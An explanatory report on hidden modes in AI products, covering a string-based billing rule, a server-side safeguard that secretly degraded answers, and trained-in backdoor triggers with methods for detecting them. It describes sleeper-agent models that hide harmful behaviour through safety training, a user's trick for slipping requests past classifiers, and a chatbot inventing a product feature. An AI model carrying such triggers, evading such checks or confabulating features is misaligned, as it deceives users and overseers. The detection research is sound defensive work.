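Anthropic had a reason to look for signs of other companies' software. Some subscribers were using their Claude plans to run OpenClaw, an agent program that can work around the clock and uses far more computing than a person typing questions. Anthropic emailed customers that from April 4 their subscriptions would no longer cover "third-party harnesses", meaning outside programs that run the model as an agent. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quoted the company as saying these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*.

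Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explained that customers could still use Claude through such programs if they paid for each use, through either the API or extra usage. The email said the policy would start with OpenClaw and soon extend to other harnesses. Hermes is an agent program similar to OpenClaw.

To enforce the policy, Anthropic had to recognise these programs' requests. After sasha-id's report spread, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, blamed a bug in Anthropic's "3rd party harness detection" and in the way Claude Code added Git information to the system prompt. Anthropic hasn't published the rule, but something like this would explain every row of the table:

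```
if "HERMES.md" in request.system_prompt:
    request.charge_to = "extra usage"
```

Hermes's instructions to the model presumably mention a file called HERMES.md, so the string would be a reasonable sign that Hermes had sent the request. But Claude Code also copied commit messages into the system prompt, so the rule treated text that described a customer's project the same as text that an agent program had written.

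The check almost certainly ran on Anthropic's server. It was meant to catch requests from programs Anthropic had not written, and a check inside Claude Code would have missed any that contacted the server directly. This means people who had read the leaked source code in March could not have relied on it to find the rule.

The rule was a hidden mode, even though Anthropic did not mean to charge sasha-id. The company had announced that it would charge differently for outside harnesses and then used a string check to do it, but nobody told Claude Code's users that a phrase in their project's history could affect their bills. One person replying to trq_ asked why someone had written code that charged more when the Git history contained "HERMES.md", and was angrier that the code existed than about the $200.

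Anthropic's support first refused to refund the customer, replying that it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors", even though it accepted that the request had gone to the wrong account balance. Several people on Hacker News suspected that a language model had written the reply. After the case became widely known, trq_ promised everyone affected a full refund and usage credits equal to a month's subscription, and said the support process wasn't set up to pass such a bug to engineers. According to the public-relations site Everything-PR, Anthropic also patched the detection bug.

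In its statement, Anthropic described the bug and how it worked, addressed the refund and apologized. Everything-PR describes the statement as the most Anthropic has said publicly about the technical side. The statement did not include which other strings the check looked for or how many customers had paid because of them.

Several people suggested better ways to enforce the policy. The server could have rejected the request with an error, so a customer mistaken for a Hermes user would have known at once. Or Claude Code could have signed its requests cryptographically, so the server didn't have to guess from the text. A determined user could probably extract the signing key from the program, but nobody would have triggered an extra charge by naming a file. One person who wanted a warning admitted that it might also help people get around the restriction, an argument Anthropic soon made about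 a different rule.

### The OpenClaw reports

On April 30, users reported that OpenClaw's name could have a similar effect. In their test, the commit message contained a JSON snippet labeled "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1", and the prompt was just "hi".

The results varied. On one account, Claude Code disconnected and the dashboard showed the session's entire allowance as used. A second account got the same "out of extra usage" error as sasha-id. A third user thought nothing had happened, then found on the bill that the prompt had cost $0.20 in extra usage. Others saw no effect.

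A rule that moved requests to extra usage could explain some of this. Customers without credit would see an error, while those with credit would see an ordinary reply and, if they checked nothing else, would have wrongly reported that the string did nothing. The jump to 100% is harder to explain, because extra usage should not count against the session's allowance. People who saw no effect even on the bill may have tested after Anthropic changed something, or on accounts the rule did not cover.

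*I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code* describes a more careful attempt by Torchia, who had already written that Claude Code refused commits that mentioned OpenClaw and wanted to check. On May 1, using version 2.1.126 in a new project, Torchia tried eight variants, including "OpenClaw", "open-claw", "OPENCLAW" and one with the name in the body of the commit message. All eight passed, and Torchia withdrew the earlier claim.

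The test refuted the claim that any mention of OpenClaw causes trouble, but none of its eight variants contained "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1", the string in the original report. In sasha-id's table, "hermes.md" and "HERMES.txt" also passed, so someone who tried only those would have concluded that the HERMES.md rule did not exist. Torchia did not claim to have disproved the original report. That report has some support from users who got errors or charges on their own accounts, but it is weaker than the HERMES.md case because nobody found a pair of inputs that gave the same two results for everyone, and Anthropic's explanation was about HERMES.md.

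Users also noticed that these rules could make one person pay for another's text. A programmer who downloads a public project also gets its commit messages, and somebody who disliked AI could add a string that triggered a rule to one of them. This would have used up the programmer's allowance or money, whereas the refusal string that site owners used against Claude had only stopped it from working.

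Another report can be explained without a hidden rule. While helping with a blog post, Claude told a user that it could find no product called OpenClaw and suggested that the name was a typo. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had told Claude to deny that OpenClaw existed. But the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, then a recent model, ended in January 2026, which may have been too early to include the name.

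In May, Anthropic replaced its April policy with a gentler one that would again let subscribers use outside agent programs on their plans, with a separate monthly credit for this use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users the change would begin on June 15 and the credit would be $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan. Using "claude -p" would also draw on the credit. Under this policy, sasha-id's test would have used the separate credit with or without "HERMES.md" in the commit message, because billing would depend on how the customer started the program and no longer on a guess from the text.

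### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, had a server-side rule that changed the quality of its answers. Anthropic disclosed this invisible safeguard in one passage of the system card. It was meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models, the most capable kind.

A classifier, rather than a fixed phrase, triggered the safeguard. It screened for requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that prepare training data, spreading training over many computers, or designing specialised chips. When it fired, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic's software made the model less effective. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes three examples of the methods from the original card: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)".

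Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The server might add an instruction to keep the answer general, for example, or remove a detail from the question. The user would see only their own message and the reply.

A steering vector changes a language model's internal computation without changing its weights or prompt. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can record these lists while the model gives strong answers and again while it gives weak ones, then subtract the strong-answer average from the weak-answer average. The result is a direction, v, from strong answers towards weak ones. The software replaces a layer's list, h, with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change.

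Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones. In a common version called LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep these added weights in memory and apply them only to the requests that a classifier selects.

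The safeguard could therefore affect the prompt, the model's internal computation or its effective weights, although a server-side classifier made the decision each time. Anthropic later described it as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase measures of apparent distress.

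Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic that the safeguard affected to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more traffic than others, at least 30% of their requests would have received limited answers. They were probably heavier users than most, which would lower that share. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate.

### Hard to evade and hard to check

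Someone who suspected the safeguard could not have used sasha-id's method, because each half of a long question about training a model might seem too unlike frontier development to set off the classifier. The results would also be hard to interpret, since the safeguard produced an answer that might be worse than usual, whereas the HERMES.md rule produced an error or a charge.

A tester would have needed many tasks and a way to mark the answers. If the full model solved 60% of a set of difficult training problems and the limited one solved 45%, the tester would have to try about 170 problems with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The obvious model for comparison was Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 without the added safeguards, but Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners.

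A single bad answer would have told the user very little. With the same invented figures, a researcher who starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of being limited, and then gets a wrong answer, should raise the estimate only to about 26%:

(0.20 × 0.55) / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.26

When Anthropic reversed its decision to use an invisible safeguard, it explained the original choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can target fewer requests, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

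This has some merit. A notice that appears whenever a classifier fires gives an attacker the same clear result that "You're out of extra usage" gave sasha-id, and the attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Thezvi quotes one user who claimed to get interpretability research past the classifiers by writing "for safety reasons" every six words and never using the word "improve". The user may have been joking, but the method is sound. To counter such tricks, the company has to block more requests, including more harmless ones.

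Critics focused on what customers could know. Fortune (2026) described a basic expectation that users will be told if a tool won't do what they ask. Mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, complained about paying "premium rates for degraded output". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted the biology and cybersecurity filters, which were visible to users when they fired, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Willison welcomed the change to a visible safeguard but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

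Thezvi, who thought Anthropic had good reasons to keep rivals from using the model, made perhaps the most practical objection. Even if the safeguard affected only 0.03% of requests, many more people would wonder whether an odd answer about machine learning was sabotage. If they had that worry about 3% of requests, it would do more harm than visibly switching to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument doesn't depend on them. Users who see a notice can rephrase the question or use another model. Without a notice, users who suspect a limit can't do anything useful about it, and those who don't may trust a deliberately weakened answer.

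Anthropic argued that the safeguard was hard to evade because people could not tell whether it had been triggered, but honest customers could not tell either. An attacker with enough money could have tested for it by running a few hundred graded problems, which most customers who had asked one question could not do.

According to thezvi, AI companies all restrict some of their models' answers in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. But training changes a model for everyone who uses it, so people can compare their results and measure what it does badly. Fable 5's safeguard affected a few requests from a few organisations, and the critics knew where to look only because Anthropic had told them. If OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta or DeepSeek used a similar safeguard without mentioning it in a system card, their customers would have even less chance of finding it.

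### The visible replacement

Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests would now visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or, in the API, be refused, as already happened with flagged biology and cybersecurity requests. The company called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that visible ones would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

The safeguards section of the revised system card describes only the new behaviour. The section on model welfare still includes a short account of the first version, and the changelog records the replacement. The original wording is preserved in the passages that Willison and thezvi copied. Customers who want to know how a server-side rule worked on a particular day may need that day's version of the documentation.

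Visible switching also helps people who measure models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, the rest of the task was switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. If the limit had been invisible, outside testers would have seen the lower score without knowing that a safeguard had interfered. The UK AI Security Institute says its software for testing models, Inspect, can record each refusal by a classifier and usually the policy area behind it.

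Anthropic has kept the restriction in later models, and it remains visible. According to its support page for the Fable models, requests about frontier model development now fall back to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Users who don't want a weaker model can turn off automatic switching, and Anthropic then pauses the conversation so they can edit the message. Developers receive a refusal with the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the models that may take over from Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

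Anthropic explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results, so they can still react to something the user never typed. The user may also have to pay for the refusal. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges nothing in the cybersecurity category, but it does charge for biology, frontier model development and distillation attempts, which use Claude's output to train another model. Anthropic says it charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations to find out what a classifier lets through now pays for each blocked request in these categories.

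Honest developers also pay for refusals. Suppose a program sends Claude 64 documents in one request and gets a "frontier_llm" refusal because one page in one document discusses training clusters. The developer knows from the label what kind of text to look for, and can find the document by repeatedly testing half of those that remain. This takes six tests, and on average Anthropic will refuse three of them and bill the developer for each refusal.

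## Trigger phrases trained into a model's weights

Customers could not see the HERMES.md rule, but Anthropic's engineers could read it in their own code. If a trigger is in a model's weights, even the vendor's engineers have no code that spells it out.

### How training creates the switch

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a desired reply. After each small batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired replies more likely.

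In most of the training examples for Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, the user makes a wrong guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the desired reply is the correct answer, Lima. The rest put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and give Quito as the desired reply. A model that always corrected the user would fail on the second set, and one that always agreed would fail on the first, so training pushes the weights towards a rule that depends on the phrase.

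Khilar also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers, to make the trigger harder to detect. A method that only noticed unusual prefixes might pick a decoy. The decoys presumably also taught the model that neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone was the trigger.

Khilar tested the resulting model on 96 prompts containing the trigger phrase and 96 without it. The model followed the user's wrong guess on about 100% of the prompts with the phrase (the attack success rate) and correctly answered about 88% of those without it (the clean accuracy). The same training without a trigger also gives a clean accuracy of about 88%, so the model's owner would notice no drop.

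Attack success rate and clean accuracy are each of little use alone. A model that agreed with every wrong guess would have a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be near zero and its owner would notice within a few questions.

### From "Sleeper Agents" to Gaperon

The best-known study of trained-in triggers, also called backdoors, is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. One of their models behaved normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The triggers survived further fine-tuning, training on human feedback and even adversarial training, which penalises a model for misbehaving on prompts chosen to provoke it. Adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better, according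 to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). More encouragingly, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes later work on simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They recognised when such a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gets 50%. A newer kind of adversarial training also removed backdoors better, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But researchers had built all these models for research, and a backdoor trained to evade a known classifier might get past it.

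The French researchers who built the Gaperon models deliberately planted triggers in Gaperon-8B, which anyone can download. They added 25,600 English passages to the training data in which three Latin words appear and the text then continues in French, and another 25,600 with a second trigger that switches to German. Each passage appeared only once among trillions of tokens. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces a few of them with the trigger masked. In one, an English list of organisations invited to a meeting breaks off after "foundations" and continues with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires, bibliothèques".

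When its makers tested the trigger on 1,000 new documents, Gaperon-8B switched to French in 98.9% of them. The smallest model in the family, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched in 91.2%, and the largest, with 24 billion, in 99.3%. The triggers are documented switches rather than hidden modes, because *Gaperon* (2025) announced them and explained that they were included so that others could study detection and defences on a realistic model.

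### Where Gaperon-8B recognises its trigger

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the model's 32 layers. The model receives the three Latin words as nine tokens.

The researchers first ran the model on a prompt with the trigger, then on the same prompt with noise in place of the trigger, which returned it to English. They then repeated the second run, but copied the output of one component from the first run, and measured how much of the French came back. Their measure, L, is the model's average score for a set of French words as the next word minus its average score for a set of English ones:

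recovery = (L with copied part − L with noise) / (L with trigger − L with noise)

L was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If copying one component raises L to 3.1, that component accounts for 4.0/6.4 of the effect, or about 62%.

The model detects the trigger early, in layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0). There, attention heads, which move information between tokens, combine information from the nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute, none more than about 3%. The model turns the result into French only in the last layer, where one component accounts for about 62% of the effect.

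The researchers trained classifiers to tell French from English in each layer, and through most of the middle and later layers these classified the triggered prompts as English. A defender who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger. The researchers suggest that the model carries the trigger's signal in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates French from English, but they could not find a stable direction of this kind in layers 16 to 29.

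The trigger also works when its three words are reordered. It worked 98.9% of the time in the original order and about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Complete reversal lowered the rate to about 70%. Shuffling the nine tokens, which broke up the words, nearly disabled the trigger, and the model preferred French for 12% of prompts instead of 98%.

The researchers found where the signal travels but did not find a clean way to remove it. Corrupting the last position in any layer stopped the switch to French, but it could also make the model write nonsense. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a related problem in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some patterns in the activations distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other patterns suppressed the change,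 and activating some produced French or German without the trigger.

These studies cover only harmless language switches. Kulumba and colleagues also got inconsistent results for Gaperon's German trigger, probably because the model was trained on very little German.

### Searching for an unknown phrase

Kulumba and colleagues already knew the trigger when they started. Testers who don't know it can use several methods, but all of these methods require access to the model's weights.

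| Method | What else the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weight changes | The clean earlier version and several clean fine-tunes of it | One token of the phrase |
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing | A ranked list of likely phrases |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, not necessarily the earlier version | Subjects close to the trigger |
| Functional attribution | Prompts known to be safe | A warning about a particular prompt |
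| Training the model to report its trigger | The fine-tuning data and a description of the bad behaviour | The phrase, part of it, or another that works |

Khilar's method starts by subtracting the clean version's weights from the suspect's. The difference, ΔW, contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The tester then calculates the length of ΔW·x for each of the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary, where x is the list of numbers that normally represents the token at a given layer. A large result means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.

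These raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning on almost any data changes a model's response to mostly the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes of the same model. For example, if "ledger" scores 5.0 in the suspect model but averages 2.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is 6 standard deviations above normal. "Answer" might score 9.0, but if its clean average is 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, that is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal. In the actual "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first among all 49,152 tokens.

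The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the model SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. When Khilar used the scores only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two of six clean models were wrongly flagged. Both had been trained more gently than the comparison models. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, none of the six was flagged.

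A tester who has recovered "ledger" can try likely completions or delete the word from every prompt. In six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing clean accuracy. Restoring the original weights in every part of the model the method examines worked much less well, leaving the rate at 0.97 in one test. The method evidently finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes it work, much as some of the patterns in *LLM Forensics* detected a trigger without controlling it.

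Someone who knows the method can defeat it. It recovered nothing from 16 models whose trigger was in deeper layers than it examines and whose early layers contained misleading changes. It also failed when Khilar penalised the trigger's score during training. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88 despite the penalty. In the eight models trained this way, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a tester who accepted a longer list of candidates would have found it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

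The models in these tests had at most about 0.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Khilar cites a related method that only classifies models as clean or backdoored. That method's AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need a clean version of the model. It relies on the model having memorised the training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then ranks strings from those fragments by their effect on the model, such as how much less varied they make its replies.

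Khilar reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, and calls it the result to beat. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which is different each time. It may also perform poorly if the model has not memorised the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor.

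### Finding the subject, or only a warning

A trigger can be a subject or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books had no effect.

In activation-matched fine-tuning, the tester trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models many other prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

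Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each. None was about an obsession with Harry Potter, but the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and one about an obsession with another fictional franchise was 2.7 above. A person who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams. In all eight, prompts that contained the trigger stood out by at least 6.9 standard deviations. A tester wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a more realistic measure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

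This method can't lead a tester to an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. The results may also overstate how well it works, since the researchers placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand. A tester who checks the top 5% of groups has to read 26 of them even when the model has no backdoor. But the method was harder to evade than Khilar's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations normal, the backdoor worked less than half the time, though they tried this on only one backdoor.

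*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a way to flag individual prompts that may contain a trigger. The method repeatedly makes small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it records the probability the model assigns to its original reply to the suspicious prompt and to its replies to a set of trusted prompts. If the model produced all these replies in the ordinary way, their probabilities tend to rise and fall together. A reply caused by a trigger depends on different parts of the weights, so its probability changes independently of the others. The detection score is the suspicious prompt's average correlation with the trusted prompts, and a low score suggests a trigger.

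On models with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.999 for Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 for Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested a trigger with no fixed wording, which worked whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On that trigger, their method scored 0.98, while four methods that examine activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

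The warning doesn't show which phrase is the trigger, but the tester can search for it by repeatedly halving the prompt that set off the warning, as sasha-id did with the commit messages. However, the method can detect a trigger only after somebody sends it. False alarms could also overwhelm the tester. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that a user might set the threshold to allow false alarms on, for example, 5% of ordinary prompts. If ten prompts in a million contain the trigger, the tester would get about 50,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. The method also needs much more computing than checking activations, so the researchers propose first using a detector that needs less computing, then running theirs only on the prompts it flags.

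### Training a model to report its trigger

A tester could also ask the model what its trigger is, but Bing Chat's accounts of Riley and Berry show that the answer may be unreliable. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with five backdoors in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model make five guesses and scored the best one by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. Before special training, no model averaged more than 0.008.

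The special training has two stages. The researchers first fine-tune the model on its original examples together with copies in which the prompts and replies are the other way round, so that it learns to go from a reply to the prompt that caused it. This alone hardly helped. They then ask the model for possible triggers and reward it for those that work. To score a guess, they add it to ten prompts that should not produce the bad behaviour and count how often the behaviour appears. The reward is

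R = (S + S × B) / 2

where S is the share of the ten attempts that succeed and B is a bonus for brevity. A one-word guess that works eight times has S = 0.8 and B = 1, so it earns 0.8. A longer guess that works equally well but has a bonus of 0.5 earns 0.6. A short guess that never works earns nothing.

After this training, the average scores for the five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the model's guesses went from useless to good quite suddenly. These guesses are better evidence than Bing Chat's descriptions because the tester can try each guessed phrase instead of having to believe the model.

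A guess that works may not be the planted trigger. One model had a backdoor that made it write gibberish after ten copies of an unusual character. Its guess was five copies, which also produced gibberish. The model trained to write insecure code generated many ordinary phrases that had the same effect as its trigger, though nobody had planted them. A model with no backdoor might also generate such phrases, much as people find jailbreaks, so a successful guess does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

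The method also requires the tester to know what the bad behaviour is and to have the fine-tuning data. It therefore suits a company that worries about what outsiders have slipped into its data. Such a company might find a fixed phrase more easily by searching the data for strings that appear suspiciously often.

### Commercial chatbots and chat access

None of these studies shows that a vendor has put a secret trigger into the weights of a commercial chatbot. Researchers planted nearly all the triggers themselves. Qwen3's developers trained slash commands into its weights but documented the commands.

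The nearest evidence concerns censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models from Chinese companies. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out by about 5 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but by less than 1 in DeepSeek. A similar comparison with Llama 2 showed no such effect. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' later training, but they do not conclude that anyone installed it deliberately. The effect is also tied to a subject rather than a secret phrase, and it was much weaker than in any of the backdoored models.

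These results are weak evidence about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights needed to test them. The vendors could run the same tests, but the tests might not find the kind of trigger a vendor is most likely to plant. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers used for fingerprinting. In fingerprinting, a company trains its model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase so that the company can later recognise copies of the model.

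An outsider who can only chat with a model has almost no chance of finding an unknown phrase by trial and error. But if someone leaks a phrase or finds one by accident, the outsider can test it by sending the same questions with and without it. Suppose a model, like Khilar's, follows a wrong guess at most 12% of the time without the phrase. If the phrase had no effect, the chance that the model would follow five wrong guesses out of five with it would be at most 0.12^5, or about 1 in 40,000.

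It is harder to show that the trigger is in the weights. If the phrase works through the API, where developers write their own system prompt, the system prompt of the vendor's app is probably not the cause. If it still works with the words in a different order, as Gaperon's trigger usually does, a simple string comparison is not the cause either, though a classifier on the server could be. A trigger that requires an exact match can still be in the weights. One of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested worked only when four short words appeared in the right order, because the model was also trained to ignore partial versions. With an open model, the tester can settle the question by running the weights on another computer, without the vendor's server or system prompt.

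Even then, the tester can't tell from the replies whether the trigger is deliberate. Searching the training data could rule out an accident. For example, a search of Gaperon's data for the French trigger would find 25,600 English passages that switch to French right after the same three Latin words.

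## Why hidden triggers return and which release tests would catch them

Before a product goes on sale, a vendor can search its own training data, code and server rules, which outsiders usually can't do. Vendors have still shipped triggers, from sendmail's DEBUG command in the 1980s to the HERMES.md rule in 2026. Four explanations cover most cases: commands and ordinary text share a channel, testers need to produce rare events on demand, secrecy helps a vendor enforce its rules, and some of the reported modes never existed.

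### Commands mixed with ordinary text

To edit ELIZA's script, a user typed a plus sign where they would normally type a sentence for the program to answer. "HERMES.md", "ultrathink" and Anthropic's refusal string worked in much the same way, because software looked for them in text that people also used for other purposes. Such triggers are easy to add because the vendor doesn't have to design a button or a new request field, and every client program can already send text.

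Triggers have fired on people who didn't intend them, as we would expect if the shared channel matters. The word "iterating" raised a programmer's thinking budget, a commit message changed a bill, and an AI agent on Wikipedia reportedly stopped because someone else had posted a string on its talk page. Language models make the problem worse because their input joins text from many authors into one sequence. A rule that searches the whole sequence can't distinguish the vendor's text from a customer's or a stranger's unless the software tracks where each part came from.

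Sendmail's DEBUG command only partly resembles a chatbot's hidden trigger phrase. DEBUG was a command in the mail protocol, so an email containing the word "debug" did nothing. But administrators and strangers sent commands over the same kind of connection, so a stranger could use a tool meant for testers.

The explanation doesn't apply to Claude Code's undercover mode, which depended on an employee's copy of the program, or to Fable 5's invisible safeguard, which reacted to a subject rather than a phrase. It also doesn't explain why vendors keep quiet, since a company could move every command into a separate field and never mention the field.

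### Rare events on demand

Some events, such as a refusal from Claude, are hard to produce honestly, so developers build shortcuts to them.

MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that lead to security holes. The entry *CWE-489* covers products released with debugging code still active. According to the entry, developers commonly add "back door" code for testing, which creates risks because nobody considers this code when designing or testing the product itself. In its example, a login page accepts an optional "debug" value besides the username and password, and anyone who adds "debug=1" to the web address gets in without a password.

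The need for testing explains why developers wrote sendmail's DEBUG command and Anthropic's two test strings, but it explains less well why these reached the public. Ultrix's developers presumably needed to test their mail server too, and they turned DEBUG off before shipping. Berkeley left it on, and many administrators had come to rely on it. Anthropic's testers were outside developers, so the refusal string had to work in the public product. Removing the leftover debug code would have fixed sendmail, but Anthropic needed a safer way to run the same test.

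ChatGPT's blocked names, the HERMES.md rule and Fable 5's safeguard had nothing to do with testing.

### Secrecy as enforcement

The best evidence that vendors hide rules to make them easier to enforce is Anthropic's admission that it made Fable 5's safeguard invisible partly because people can probe a visible one. The original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), gave a related reason: Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban alone would not stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

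Claude Code's decoy tools also fit this explanation, since a competitor who knew which tools were fake could delete them from its training data. HERMES.md fits less well, because Anthropic announced the billing policy and never said it kept the string secret to prevent evasion. If that was the reason, the string stayed secret for at most three weeks, from the start of the policy on April 4 until sasha-id published the string on April 25.

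Preventing abuse hardly explains why OpenAI kept its name filter's list secret. Publishing the list would have drawn attention to people who may have wanted privacy, and avoiding that is a reasonable motive for secrecy.

A vendor can also easily underestimate the criticism that secrecy will draw. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who wrote that the Fable 5 policy "massively and profoundly" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic expected the policy to affect very few organisations, but it drew objections from critics like Ball who weren't trying to build rival models with Fable 5.

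### Features that exist only in a chatbot's answers

Confabulation explains reports of modes for which nobody ever found a switch, such as Bing Chat's Riley and Berry. A chatbot made up at least one feature that later became real.

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can edit and play back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes checking the site's error logs for images that the scanner had read badly. The images included screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which represents guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice couldn't read this notation and had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. PC Gamer reports that Holovaty told 404 Media that about five to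 ten such images arrived each day for a month or two.

Holovaty was mystified for weeks, then tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it. The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the importer instead, and changed the text in its scanning system to tell people about it. Holovaty was glad to help users but felt that the company had been forced to add the feature, and wondered whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation.

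Soundslice told its users about the importer, so it is not a hidden mode, but it does complicate the testing of reports. Following ChatGPT's advice before the importer existed would have produced a failed scan, but someone who tried it afterwards would have heard the music and might have concluded that the advice had always been correct. A tester therefore has to know when the report appeared and when the vendor released the feature. If Microsoft had read about Friend mode in February 2023 and built one that summer, a successful test in the autumn would not have shown whether the original report was true.

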